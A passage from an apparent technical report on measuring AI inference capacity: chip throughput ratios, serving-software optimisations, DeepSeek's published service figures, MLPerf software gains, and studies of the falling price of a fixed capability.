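Even for closely related chips such as the B200 and B300, relative measured output can vary with the speed each user gets. The B300 has about 1.5 times the arithmetic capacity of the B200. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, with results up to July 2026, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 255 output tokens per second on each B200 and 247 on each B300 when every user gets 75 tokens per second, so the B300 is 3 percent slower. At 100 tokens per second per user, it lists 117 for the B200 and 193 for the B300, which makes the B300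 about 65 percent faster. The two chips ran different serving software, which may account for some of these differences.

Ordinary AI chips may be the wrong comparison for systems built to reply very quickly. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI and other leading laboratories are evaluating such systems, from Cerebras and from Nvidia's Groq line, which trade total output for speed per user. A laboratory would buy them for that speed, which a FLOP/s rating does not measure.

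One AA-AgentPerf test gives a GB300-to-H200 ratio of 24 per megawatt and 41 per chip. These figures imply that a GB300 draws about 1.7 times as much power as an H200. A rule that counts chips needs the ratio per chip, and one that limits a site's electricity needs the ratio per megawatt. Nvidia claims a ratio of 50 per megawatt, which would be about 85 per chip if the same difference in power applied.

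Performance-per-dollar ratios help buyers, but they can't convert a stock of chips to a common unit, because a price cut would change the ratio without changing how many tokens each chip produces. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, reports preview results in which Amazon's chip delivered up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar on AgentX. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, give Google's TPUv7 an advantage of up to 50 percent in performance per dollar over the B200 and B300, with every chip using 8-bit numbers and answering single requests.

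Each measurement also depends on the software used at the time. IT-Online attributes the claimed 50-fold ratio to both Nvidia's software and its new hardware, so the ratio does not measure the chips alone. Software can even reverse the ranking of chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) presents a vendor's claim that its tuned software made a smaller DeepSeek model run faster on B200s than on any comparable published GB300 system.

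Multiplying such ratios together can mislead. Koparkar claims that Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on AgentX, a result that was awaiting review by SemiAnalysis. Multiplying that by the earlier 15 would give Vera Rubin a 450-fold advantage over Hopper. But each number is a maximum, and the two maxima may occur at different speeds, so there may be no workload with a 450-fold advantage.

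### What equal H100-equivalents can hide

Suppose one operator has 38,000 H200s and another has 10,000 GB300s. Each has about 38,000 H100-equivalents by TPP, so a regulator using that unit would treat them as equal. At the AA-AgentPerf rates, the first could run about 53,000 coding agents at once and the second about 575,000, nearly 11 times as many.

The error is much smaller for a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. Ten thousand B200s have the same TPP as about 23,000 H200s, and on Nvidia's figures they do the work of 40,000, so the conversion is off by less than a factor of two. The conversion should also be fairly accurate for prefill of new text and for training, where arithmetic matters most. If two operators have the same mix of chips and similar software, H100-equivalents rank them correctly for any workload, because any error in the conversion rate affects both totals in the same proportion.

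An analyst with a mixed stock of chips can avoid the worst mistakes by keeping a separate count for each type and converting it separately for each relevant workload. In the example, that means multiplying 38,000 chips by 1.4 agents per chip and 10,000 by 57.5. An analyst who has only a single total in H100-equivalents cannot recover the count of each type from it.

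## Correcting for serving software

A conversion rate for a chip holds only for the software used in the test. Operators run models through serving software, which determines how requests are grouped into a single pass through the parameters, where KV caches are stored and how a model is divided among chips. Two widely used packages, vLLM and SGLang, are open source, and Nvidia offers its own, TensorRT-LLM. When developers improve one of these packages, the same chips produce more tokens.

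### Keeping the batch full

Simple serving software starts a batch of requests together and waits for the last one to finish before starting the next batch. Suppose four replies need 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. The batch runs for 1,000 steps and could produce 4,000 tokens, but it produces only 1,600 because three of its four places are empty for most of the run. Continuous batching gives each place to a waiting request as soon as the previous reply ends. It gains nothing if all replies have the same length or no requests are waiting.

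A bigger batch needs memory for more KV caches. Simple software reserves enough for the longest request it accepts. For Kimi K2.6 with a limit of 128,000 tokens, that is 4.5 gigabytes per request, although a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output fills only 0.3 gigabytes. Paged memory divides the cache into small blocks and allocates them as the text grows, so about 14 times as many requests of that size fit. Paging can't make more room once the memory is full of caches in use.

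*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that AMD's ATOM software could not batch requests when DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026. The software had space for only one request's cache, so a second user had to wait. Within weeks, AMD's engineers had it serving up to 512 requests at once.

Prompt caching reuses stored KV caches, which reduces the computation needed for long agent sessions and for requests that share standing instructions. In MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark of coding and business agents, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 at the 300th (NVIDIA, 2026). If one session grew steadily between those two points, a system without a cache would process about 35 million input tokens, compared with about 200,000 with perfect reuse.

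Reuse ends at the first token that differs from the stored text, because the keys and values after that point depend on everything before them. With Kimi K3's fixed-size summaries, reuse can end earlier. According to SemiAnalysis, vLLM stores a summary only every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, so a match that ends between two stored points can be reused only up to the first of them. Caching also does not change the work of decode.

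### Combining or separating prefill and decode

With chunked prefill, the time a batch takes is the larger of its total arithmetic time and total data-movement time, instead of their sum. The sum is never more than twice the larger time, so chunked prefill can at most double output. It comes close to that only when arithmetic and data movement take about equally long.

Epoch AI's formulas don't account for new inputs interrupting replies in progress when the same chips handle both stages. Many large operators avoid this by running separate pools of chips. One pool reads the input, then sends the KV cache over the network to the other, which writes the reply. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, found that separate pools increased the output of Nvidia chips at almost every speed per user. On AMD's MI355X they helped only with large batches and slow replies, probably because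 AMD's software was less mature.

The sizes of the two pools have to match the traffic. If users start sending longer documents, the prefill chips fall behind while the decode chips wait for work. Separate pools and chunked prefill address the same problem, so an operator who already uses one gains less from adding the other.

### More tokens from each read of the parameters

Speculative decoding gets several tokens of a reply from one read of the parameters. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Some models instead have extra parts trained to predict these tokens, a method called multi-token prediction. In one DeepSeek-R1 setup that Patel and colleagues tested, multi-token prediction cut the cost of a million tokens from 25.1 cents to 5.7 cents.

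Checking the guesses uses computing capacity that would otherwise be idle, and large batches leave little of that capacity free. Shan and colleagues found that multi-token prediction tended to reduce output at the high-throughput end of their tests. In models that use different parameters for different tokens, the chips may also have to fetch parameters that only the rejected guesses needed.

Quantization makes each read smaller by storing numbers with fewer bits. Kimi K2.6's parameters would take up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits, compared with 500 at 4 bits. With a batch of 100 requests, where parameters make up most of the traffic, going from 8 bits to 4 cuts the time decode spends moving data almost in half, from 1,786 milliseconds to 918. With 5,000 requests, the KV caches make up most of the traffic, so the same change saves only about a fifth of the time. Arithmetic also speeds up if the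 chip has circuits for the shorter format, but the H100 has none for 4-bit arithmetic. Below some number of bits, which depends on the model, the answers get worse.

### Spreading a mixture of experts over many chips

Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have 256 experts in each layer and use 8 per token. With 100 requests in a batch, the average expert therefore receives about three tokens per step, and a chip fetches all of that expert's parameters to process those three tokens.

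Wide expert parallelism places the experts on many chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. All the chips share one copy of the model and combine their requests into one large batch. In an example from Patel and colleagues, 32 chips split the 670 billion parameters of DeepSeek-R1, so each chip reads about 21 billion. If the same chips worked in four groups of eight, each with its own copy of the model, each chip would read about 84 billion.

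Tokens must travel between chips at every such layer, so the technique needs fast links. It also needs many requests, since a small batch leaves some experts idle and others overloaded. At 60 tokens per second per user, Patel and colleagues measured almost three times as much output per chip from GB200s in a 72-chip rack as from B200s in an eight-chip server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the batches were small enough for one server to handle, and the rack had almost no advantage.

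### DeepSeek's service in early 2025

DeepSeek has published operating figures for a service that combined several of these techniques. It ran the V3 and R1 models on nodes of eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same peak arithmetic speed but slower links. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), the company spread each model's experts across nodes to get larger batches and reduce the memory each chip had to read. To hide the resulting network delays, it split each batch in two, so that chips could compute on one half while data for the other half was in transit.

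Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports 608 billion input tokens over 24 hours, 342 billion of them from the cache, and 168 billion output tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a cloud vendor's article, gives the rates per node. Dividing the totals by those rates shows how many nodes each stage needed.

| Stage | Tokens per second, whole service | Tokens per second, each node | Nodes |
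|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 7.04 million | 73,700 | 95.5 |
| Decode | 1.94 million | 14,800 | 131.4 |

The sum is about 227 nodes, which matches DeepSeek's reported average of 226.75, so the 14,800 figure applies only to nodes in the decode pool. Multiplying it by the total number of nodes would overestimate output by 73 percent. Averaged over all nodes, the service produced about 8,600 output tokens per second per node, or 1,070 per chip.

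The figures also show that caching cut prefill work by more than half but the total number of nodes by only about a third. Excluding cached input, each prefill node processed about 32,000 tokens per second. At that rate, processing all 608 billion input tokens without caching would have taken 218 prefill nodes instead of 95, and the whole service would have needed 350 nodes.

DeepSeek processed about 2,770 tokens per second per chip, counting new input and output together. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* lists a peak of 1,376 in results up to August 2026, well over a year later. DeepSeek's requests may have been shorter than the benchmark's 8,000 tokens, which would have raised its throughput. But output made up a larger share of its tokens, and output tokens usually take more work than input tokens. A public benchmark can evidently fall well short of what a skilled operator gets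 from its own chips.

Chips with much lower arithmetic throughput can still do a good deal of this work. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that a node of H20s, another Nvidia chip for China, generated 5,700 output tokens per second with 4,096-token inputs. That is 39 percent of the rate of DeepSeek's H800 decode nodes, although the H20 has only 15 percent of the H800's peak 8-bit throughput.

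### Measured gains on unchanged chips

MLPerf Inference, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, makes it possible to compare the same hardware over time. Nvidia first entered its GB300 rack in version 5.1 (September 2025). The cloud company Nebius entered the same type of rack with newer software in version 6.0 (April 2026). Nvidia divided the results by the number of chips to get output tokens per second per chip.

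| Model and test | September 2025 | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

Nvidia advertises the figure in the first row. The server test requires a minimum reply speed, whereas the offline test counts only total output. On DeepSeek-R1, the rack's server result was 50 percent of its offline result in September and 82 percent in April. Much of the 2.77-fold server gain came from narrowing this gap, most of which is now gone. The rest is the 1.68-fold gain in the offline test. Nvidia credits fewer and faster small programs on the chip and a better division of requests among chips.

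Even the smaller gain on DeepSeek-R1 is larger than the gain from some new hardware. In the September round, NVIDIA listed 2,327 tokens per second per GB200 on the same server test, so moving to the GB300 raised throughput by 25 percent.

The latest round, version 6.1 of September 2026, continued the trend. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* claims software gains of up to 1.6 times over version 6.0 but does not say on which model, so this figure cannot safely be multiplied by the earlier 2.77. Rißka, in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, reports that an Intel system with the same setup gained up to 36 percent. He also reports a rise of about 5.7 times in results over the year, but that includes the effects of new chips and larger systems as well as software.

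Vendors choose what to submit to MLPerf. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia, AMD and Intel entered different systems, models and tests in version 6.0. SemiAnalysis runs the InferenceX tests itself, and the gains there vary widely between chips.

| Chip | Model | Period | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | DeepSeek-R1 | four months to February 2026 | none |
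| GB200 | DeepSeek-R1 | just over a month, early 2026 | 1.2 |
| B200 | DeepSeek-R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | up to 2 |
| MI355X | DeepSeek-R1 | December 2025 to January 2026 | up to 2 |
| B200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about six weeks from release | 1.7 |
| B300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | less than a week | 3 |
| MI355X | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about a month from release | over 100 |

The hundredfold gain is real, but it started from software that barely worked, generating one or two tokens per second for each user. AMD's engineers replaced slow general-purpose code with code written for the chip and got the model's native 4-bit format running. The B200's 1.7-fold gain is a better guide to ordinary progress, since Nvidia chips ran the model properly from the first day. At 50 tokens per second per user, the B200's output rose from 300,000 to almost 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt, while the power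 per chip stayed the same.

The H200, by contrast, gained nothing on R1 because, according to Patel and colleagues, its software was already close to the chip's theoretical limit. Gains seem to come mostly in the first months after a new chip or model appears. An early benchmark of a new pairing is therefore likely to go out of date within weeks, while one for an old chip and an old model may hold for much longer.

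Many of these improvements reach every operator with the right chips, because the developers publish them. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes to open serving software that developers made using the AgentX benchmark as a guide. This sharing raises output without changing the ranking of operators who own similar hardware. It helps owners of other chips less. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues judged AMD more than six months behind Nvidia in open software that combines 4-bit numbers, separate pools and wide expert parallelism.

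### Why gains do not simply multiply

Epoch AI's formulas can show how optimisations interact. For a GB200 rack running at its peak ratings and serving 870 Kimi K2.6 requests, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, prefill takes 870 milliseconds of arithmetic. Decode takes 1,303 milliseconds of data movement but only 261 milliseconds of arithmetic. If prefill and decode don't overlap, the batch takes 2,173 milliseconds.

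The next calculations add chunked prefill, speculative decoding and prompt caching, both separately and together. At Epoch AI's assumed rate of three tokens per pass, speculative decoding cuts the data movement in decode to a third. Prompt caching supplies 90 percent of the input, which cuts prefill time to about 87 milliseconds.

| Software | Time for the batch (ms) | Output tokens per second | Gain |
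|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 2,173 | 400,000 | 1 |
| Chunked prefill | 1,304 | 667,000 | 1.7 |
| Speculative decoding | 1,304 | 667,000 | 1.7 |
| Prompt caching | 1,390 | 626,000 | 1.6 |
| Chunked prefill and speculative decoding | 1,131 | 769,000 | 1.9 |
| Chunked prefill and prompt caching | 1,304 | 667,000 | 1.7 |
| Speculative decoding and prompt caching | 521 | 1,670,000 | 4.2 |
| All three | 435 | 2,000,000 | 5.0 |

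Speculative decoding makes decode three times as fast but raises total output only by a factor of 1.7, because prefill takes as long as before. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.6 to 2 for the total gain. Chunked prefill and speculative decoding together raise output by a factor of 1.9, less than the 2.8 obtained by multiplying their separate gains, because both reduce the time spent waiting on memory, after which arithmetic speed limits output.

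Caching adds nothing to chunked prefill alone, since it saves arithmetic while the rack is waiting for data. Add speculative decoding, and the same cache multiplies output by 2.6. Caching and speculative decoding together even beat the product of their separate gains, 4.2 against 2.6, because one shortens prefill and the other decode. An estimator therefore has to recalculate the whole batch for each combination of software. (The rows with speculative decoding are somewhat optimistic, as they leave out the arithmetic spent on rejected guesses.)

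The benefit of speculative decoding also depends on batch size and input length. With chunked prefill and all-new input, it stops helping at a batch of about 1,090 requests, when arithmetic becomes the limit even without it. Longer inputs lower that threshold. In Epoch AI's version of the calculation, it falls from 870 requests to 130 when inputs grow from 8,000 tokens to 25,000.

Optimisations that work well alone can also work badly together, for reasons that no formula covers. Patel and colleagues found this on AMD's MI355X. SemiAnalysis and AMD had both calculated that combining separate pools, wide expert parallelism and 4-bit numbers should beat a single server. At higher speeds per user, the combination did worse because AMD had not yet tuned its code for it.

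### The ceiling that hardware sets

For all-new input, this rack can produce at most 769,000 output tokens per second with any serving software, because at that rate its arithmetic units are never idle. At 65 percent of peak arithmetic, the share Epoch AI fitted to real tests, the limit is 500,000. The higher of SemiAnalysis' measurements for the GB200 is equivalent to about 105,000 per rack. Software could therefore still raise output about fivefold, or sevenfold if it kept the arithmetic units perfectly busy. Two more improvements as large as the 2.7-fold one in MLPerf would produce the full sevenfold increase.

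The ceiling depends on the model and workload as well as the chip. In the table, caching 90 percent of the input raised output to 2 million tokens per second, well above the limit for new text. If the cache supplied all of the input, the arithmetic for decode alone would allow about 3.3 million, but memory would limit output before it reached that rate.

Memory size can limit a chip's output far more than its arithmetic speed does. DeepSeek-R1's parameters take up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits, more than the 640 in a server with eight H100s, so an operator has to split the model over several servers with slow links between them. At 50 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis measured 74 tokens per second on each H100. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 for the H200, which has the same peak arithmetic speed but enough memory to hold the model in one server. When users can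 wait longer, output peaks at 1,376 on the H100 and 2,965 on the H200. Software allows the H100 to run the model, but it hasn't made up for the chip's smaller memory.

Better serving software can help more when replies must be very fast, but at the expense of total output. TileRT runs the whole decode stage as one continuous program, which avoids the start-up delays that slow conventional software. On eight B200s, it gave a single GLM-5 user 340 tokens per second, almost twice the best conventional result. But it could serve only one request at a time and processed 160 tokens per second per chip. A conventional GB300 setup processed 240 per chip while giving each user 154 tokens per second.

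An analyst who doesn't know what software a rack runs can use a public measurement as the low estimate and the arithmetic ceiling as the high one. For the GB200 rack with all-new input, the range is roughly 105,000 to 500,000 output tokens per second. An operator with poor software could fall below the low estimate, as owners of AMD chips did in the first weeks after DeepSeek V4 Pro's release.

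## Correcting for the falling cost of a fixed capability

Better serving software makes a given model run faster. An operator can also switch to a newer model that does the same task with fewer parameters or fewer tokens, so the same chips finish more tasks. To estimate the gain from switching, an analyst has to count completed tasks instead of tokens. AI companies rarely publish how much chip time a task takes, so researchers mostly track prices. But prices also fall for reasons that don't increase the number of tasks a fixed stock of chips can complete.

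### Smaller models, sparser models and shorter answers

In distillation, a developer has a large, capable model write many worked solutions and then trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model costs less to run each time it is used. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so going from 70 billion parameters to 7 billion cuts the arithmetic per token tenfold, excluding attention. At 4 bits per parameter, the memory needed to store the parameters falls from 35 gigabytes to 3.5.

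In a review of its work from 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most capable models of the day by a year or less on several measures. The gap may be wider in real use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also predicts that models below some size can't be good general agents, however they are trained.

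Sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, reduce the arithmetic needed per token but not the memory. Kimi K2.6 needs only as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 32 billion parameters, but its operator must store all of its one trillion parameters, which takes 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter instead of 16. An operator with only a few small chips doesn't have enough memory to benefit from the reduced arithmetic.

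*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared open models by GPQA Diamond score and the cost of running the test. Mixture-of-experts models gave the best value at moderate and high cost. Dense models gave better value at the lowest scores, but none had an error rate much below 40 percent. The mixture-of-experts models also tended to be newer, so better data or training may explain part of their lead.

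A newer model may also write less, because developers can train reasoning models to keep their intermediate text short, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Halving the text saves more than half the work of decode. The chips make half as many passes through the parameters, and each pass also reads the cache of everything written so far, so total cache reads fall to about a quarter when the question is short.

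Developers can't always cut both chip time per token and the number of tokens, because a smaller model uses less chip time per token but may need more tokens to solve the same problem.

### What the price studies measured

The simplest statistic is the list price of a token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026, a decline by a factor of roughly 3.9 a year. The median is weak evidence about capability because it drops whenever companies add small, cheap models to their range.

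Most researchers therefore fix a test score and measure the lowest cost of reaching it. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, calls this "expenditure at fixed score". It has no finite value for a model that can't reach the score, so a price series for any capability begins only when some model first reaches that score.

In March 2025, Epoch AI applied this idea to the price per token. Using six benchmarks and about three years of models, it tracked the price of matching earlier milestones. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across all the milestones, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900, with the fastest falls in the most recent year.

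A price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. If a reasoning model charges half as much per token but writes ten times as many, this method shows a saving even though the total cost is five times higher. Epoch AI has since described its 2025 figures as poor evidence, both for this reason and because they were unusually vulnerable to distortion by models tuned to the benchmarks.

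Gundlach and colleagues priced whole runs of a benchmark instead. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the cheapest prices on offer, which they recovered from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond, this gave them 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted an equation of this form:

log(price of the run) = a + b × (score) + c × (time in years)

The score enters on a logit scale, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), so a rise from 90 to 95 percent counts almost four times as much as one from 50 to 55. The coefficient c gives the change in price at a constant score, so a value of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

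The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. By these estimates, the price of a given result fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They also report a factor of 4.7 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, but from only 13 data points. Its 90 percent interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data don't rule out a rise in price.

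Using five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of achieving a given score has fallen about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold per year. In a summary of the work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that costs fell 7- to 10-fold per year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

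Roodman and Bye's most striking example is a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach it for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold decline, or about 80-fold per year. The example is far from typical because it starts when the score was new. They find that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold per year at first and 4.7-fold per year two years later.

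*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected cost of a correct answer by dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and is right 20 percent of the time costs 50 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 20 cents per attempt and is right 80 percent of the time costs 25 cents. This assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer and stop. By this measure, small models were cheapest for basic arithmetic problems, large ones for questions that needed a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for complex quantitative problems. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and by a factor of 3.2 a year on another.

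Zhu (2026) estimated a much lower rate in *The Price of Intelligence*. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability estimate per model, then used posted prices to calculate how the price per token changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 40 percent a year, or by a factor of 1.7. Handling errors in the capability estimates differently, or choosing other benchmarks, gives factors between 1.4 and 2.4. An OECD index that Zhu cites fell about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025, or by a factor of roughly 2.4 a year.

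| Study | What it priced | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A token from a model at a set score | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | One run of a benchmark at a constant score | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest way to reach a set score | 13 times |
| Erol and colleagues | One correct answer | 3.2 and 24.5 times |
| Zhu | A token at constant capability, across the market | 1.7 times |

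Zhu's index covers every model on sale, including those a careful buyer would avoid, whereas Roodman and Bye follow only the best bargain. This can't fully explain the gap between their results, because when Zhu looked only at the cheapest of the more capable models, the price per token still fell by a factor of just 2.3 a year, though with large uncertainty. A price per token also misses any saving from shorter answers, and the two studies cover different years and levels of capability.

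Zhu tried to settle the matter by calculating the cost of completed tasks, but could not establish a decline. Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in mid-2026, and had to apply them to earlier months. They covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. The result neither supports nor contradicts the 13-fold rate.

Zhu's monthly data show that the cost fell unevenly, which an annual rate hides. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index, and there was no measurable fall in the first seven months of 2026. The prices of existing models hardly changed. An operator's output per chip probably follows the same pattern, jumping when a better model comes out and changing little in between.

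### Fewer tokens at a higher price

The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can fall much faster than the cost. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort matched that score with about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell only about threefold, because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was more expensive.

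The token count fell 8.6-fold, so the price per token must have risen about 2.9-fold:

43 ÷ 5 = 8.6

8.6 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.9

The gain for the owner of a fixed stock of chips depends on why the price per token rose. If GPT-5.2 takes no more chip time per token than o4-mini and OpenAI charged more, the same chips could solve 8.6 times as many problems. If the higher price reflects a larger model and OpenAI's margin stayed the same, the gain is smaller than the threefold fall in cost, because part of that fall came from cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls 30 percent a year, or by a factor of about 1.3 over eight months. Dividing the threefold fall by that factor leaves a gain of about 2.4 times.

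The evidence isn't enough to choose between 2.4 and 8.6, because OpenAI publishes neither the size of these models nor its margins. An analyst using only token counts would choose 8.6, while one using only the bill would choose 3.

### Which part of a price fall reaches a fixed stock of chips

The price of a task is the product of four quantities:

price per task = markup × cost of computing time × computing time per token × tokens per task

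Markup is the price divided by the provider's own cost. Computing time means time on a standard chip, such as an H100. Serving software and model size both affect the third quantity, so a fall in price can have five sources. Invented figures illustrate how these sources might combine to produce a tenfold fall in price.

| Source of the fall | Factor | Does a fixed stock of chips do more? |
|---|---|---|
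| Lower margin | 1.6 | No |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | No |
| Better serving software | 1.5 | Yes |
| Smaller or sparser model | 1.5 | Yes |
| Fewer tokens per task | 2.0 | Yes |

The five factors multiply to about 10, but the last three multiply to only 4.5. An analyst who treated the fall in price as the gain in output would overstate the gain by a factor of more than two. Cheaper hardware lets an operator with a fixed budget buy more computing power, but a chip count would already include any extra chips, so adding that gain again through the price would count it twice.

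Gundlach and colleagues make a rough division of this kind with real data. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. They attribute the difference between the price declines of closed and open models to shrinking margins, then divide the open-model decline by the decline in hardware prices.

| Fall in price per year | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
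| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Open models, hardware price removed | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Excluding closed models removes more than half of the headline rate on the mathematics problems. The rate that remains on both tests is a little over 3. Gundlach and colleagues attribute it to algorithms, broadly defined to include training data, distillation and sparse models. Because it is a remainder, it also includes the effects of better serving software and shorter answers, and their method can't separate these from one another. If an analyst has already raised tokens per second to account for new serving software, also multiplying by 3 would count the software twice.

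The estimate is uncertain, with 90 percent intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 for the mathematics problems. Both rows for open models cover only those that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. With every open model included, the remainder drops to 1.9 on the mathematics problems and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond figure would mean that the average open model became slightly less efficient for its score. The threefold gain therefore applies to operators who pick their models well and switch when a better one appears.

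Some of the remaining gain may come from hardware. Gundlach and colleagues correct for the falling price of raw performance, but newer chips also have more memory and faster links. Epoch AI compared inference capacity with compute and estimated that these improvements produced a 1.8-fold gain for agents in a year, beyond the growth in arithmetic. If hosts of open models moved to such chips during the study, someone who kept the old ones would not get all of the threefold gain. Short science questions need much less cache than agents do, so the correction for these benchmarks is probably well below 1.8.

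Prices may also be a poor guide to cost. If hosts of open models accepted thinner margins as competition grew, the method would overstate technical progress. Zhu cautions that list prices may be far from cost in a market with subsidised and strategic pricing.

The correction also depends on the age of the capability. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium when they first reach a level of performance, until competition removes it. Any part of the early 75-fold yearly price fall that comes from losing this premium does not increase what a fixed stock of chips can do. By the time a capability is two years old, the premium should have mostly gone. Dividing the later rate of 4.7 by the yearly fall in hardware prices gives about 3.3, almost the same as the estimate from open models. The match could be a coincidence, as the two studies use different data, but it makes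 3 a reasonable central figure for a capability that is no longer new. The chip time needed for a newly reached capability could fall much faster, since developers have had less time to distil the model and shorten its reasoning.

### The rising cost of the best result

These estimates all hold capability fixed, but the best available result has become more expensive because developers have built larger models and let them reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running the leading model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

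Hardware became cheaper over the same period, so if margins stayed the same, computation must have grown faster than the price. After adjusting for hardware prices, the 3- to 18-fold increase in price corresponds to a roughly 4- to 26-fold increase in computation. An operator who always ran the leading model on a fixed stock of chips would therefore complete fewer tasks each year.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how quickly scores rose over time, then repeated the calculation with the cost of the run held constant to see how much progress came from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant cut the yearly improvement among good-value models by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale. On the mathematics problems, it cut the improvement only from 2.6 to 2.2. A separate calculation for the top-scoring models on GPQA Diamond showed no effect of cost, but it had only seven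 data points.

The philosopher Toby Ord has asked what this means for agents, whose tasks have been getting longer. An agent's hourly rate is the cost of a task divided by the hours a person would need for it. That rate would fall quickly if tasks grew longer at the same cost, but it would not fall at all if their cost rose as fast as their length.

Ord expects the burden of computation at inference to last. According to Epoch AI's account of the argument, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, mainly helps by teaching the model to make good use of longer outputs. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more computation at inference raised the score on competition mathematics from about 20 percent to 80, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 percent to 66. Ord infers that matching the gain from 100 times more inference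 would take 10,000 times more of this training. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but has to pay for long outputs each time the model produces them.

Epoch AI accepts that hard tasks often need many steps and that the first systems to do them will be expensive. It objects that Ord's cost figures cover only models that were the best of their time, and so leave out the later fall in the cost of each capability. A task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later if prices fell tenfold a year. Epoch AI also distrusts the 10,000-fold figure because the chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and because training methods have improved since o1.

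Both trends can hold at once, and they have opposite effects on the output of a fixed stock of chips. Suppose an operator's chips can complete 1,000 of today's hardest feasible tasks per day. If efficiency at a fixed capability triples in a year, the same chips will then complete 3,000 of those tasks per day. If the hardest tasks feasible by then take ten times as much computation as today's hardest tasks take now, the chips will complete 100 of them per day.

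## Checking that benchmark results can bear the estimate

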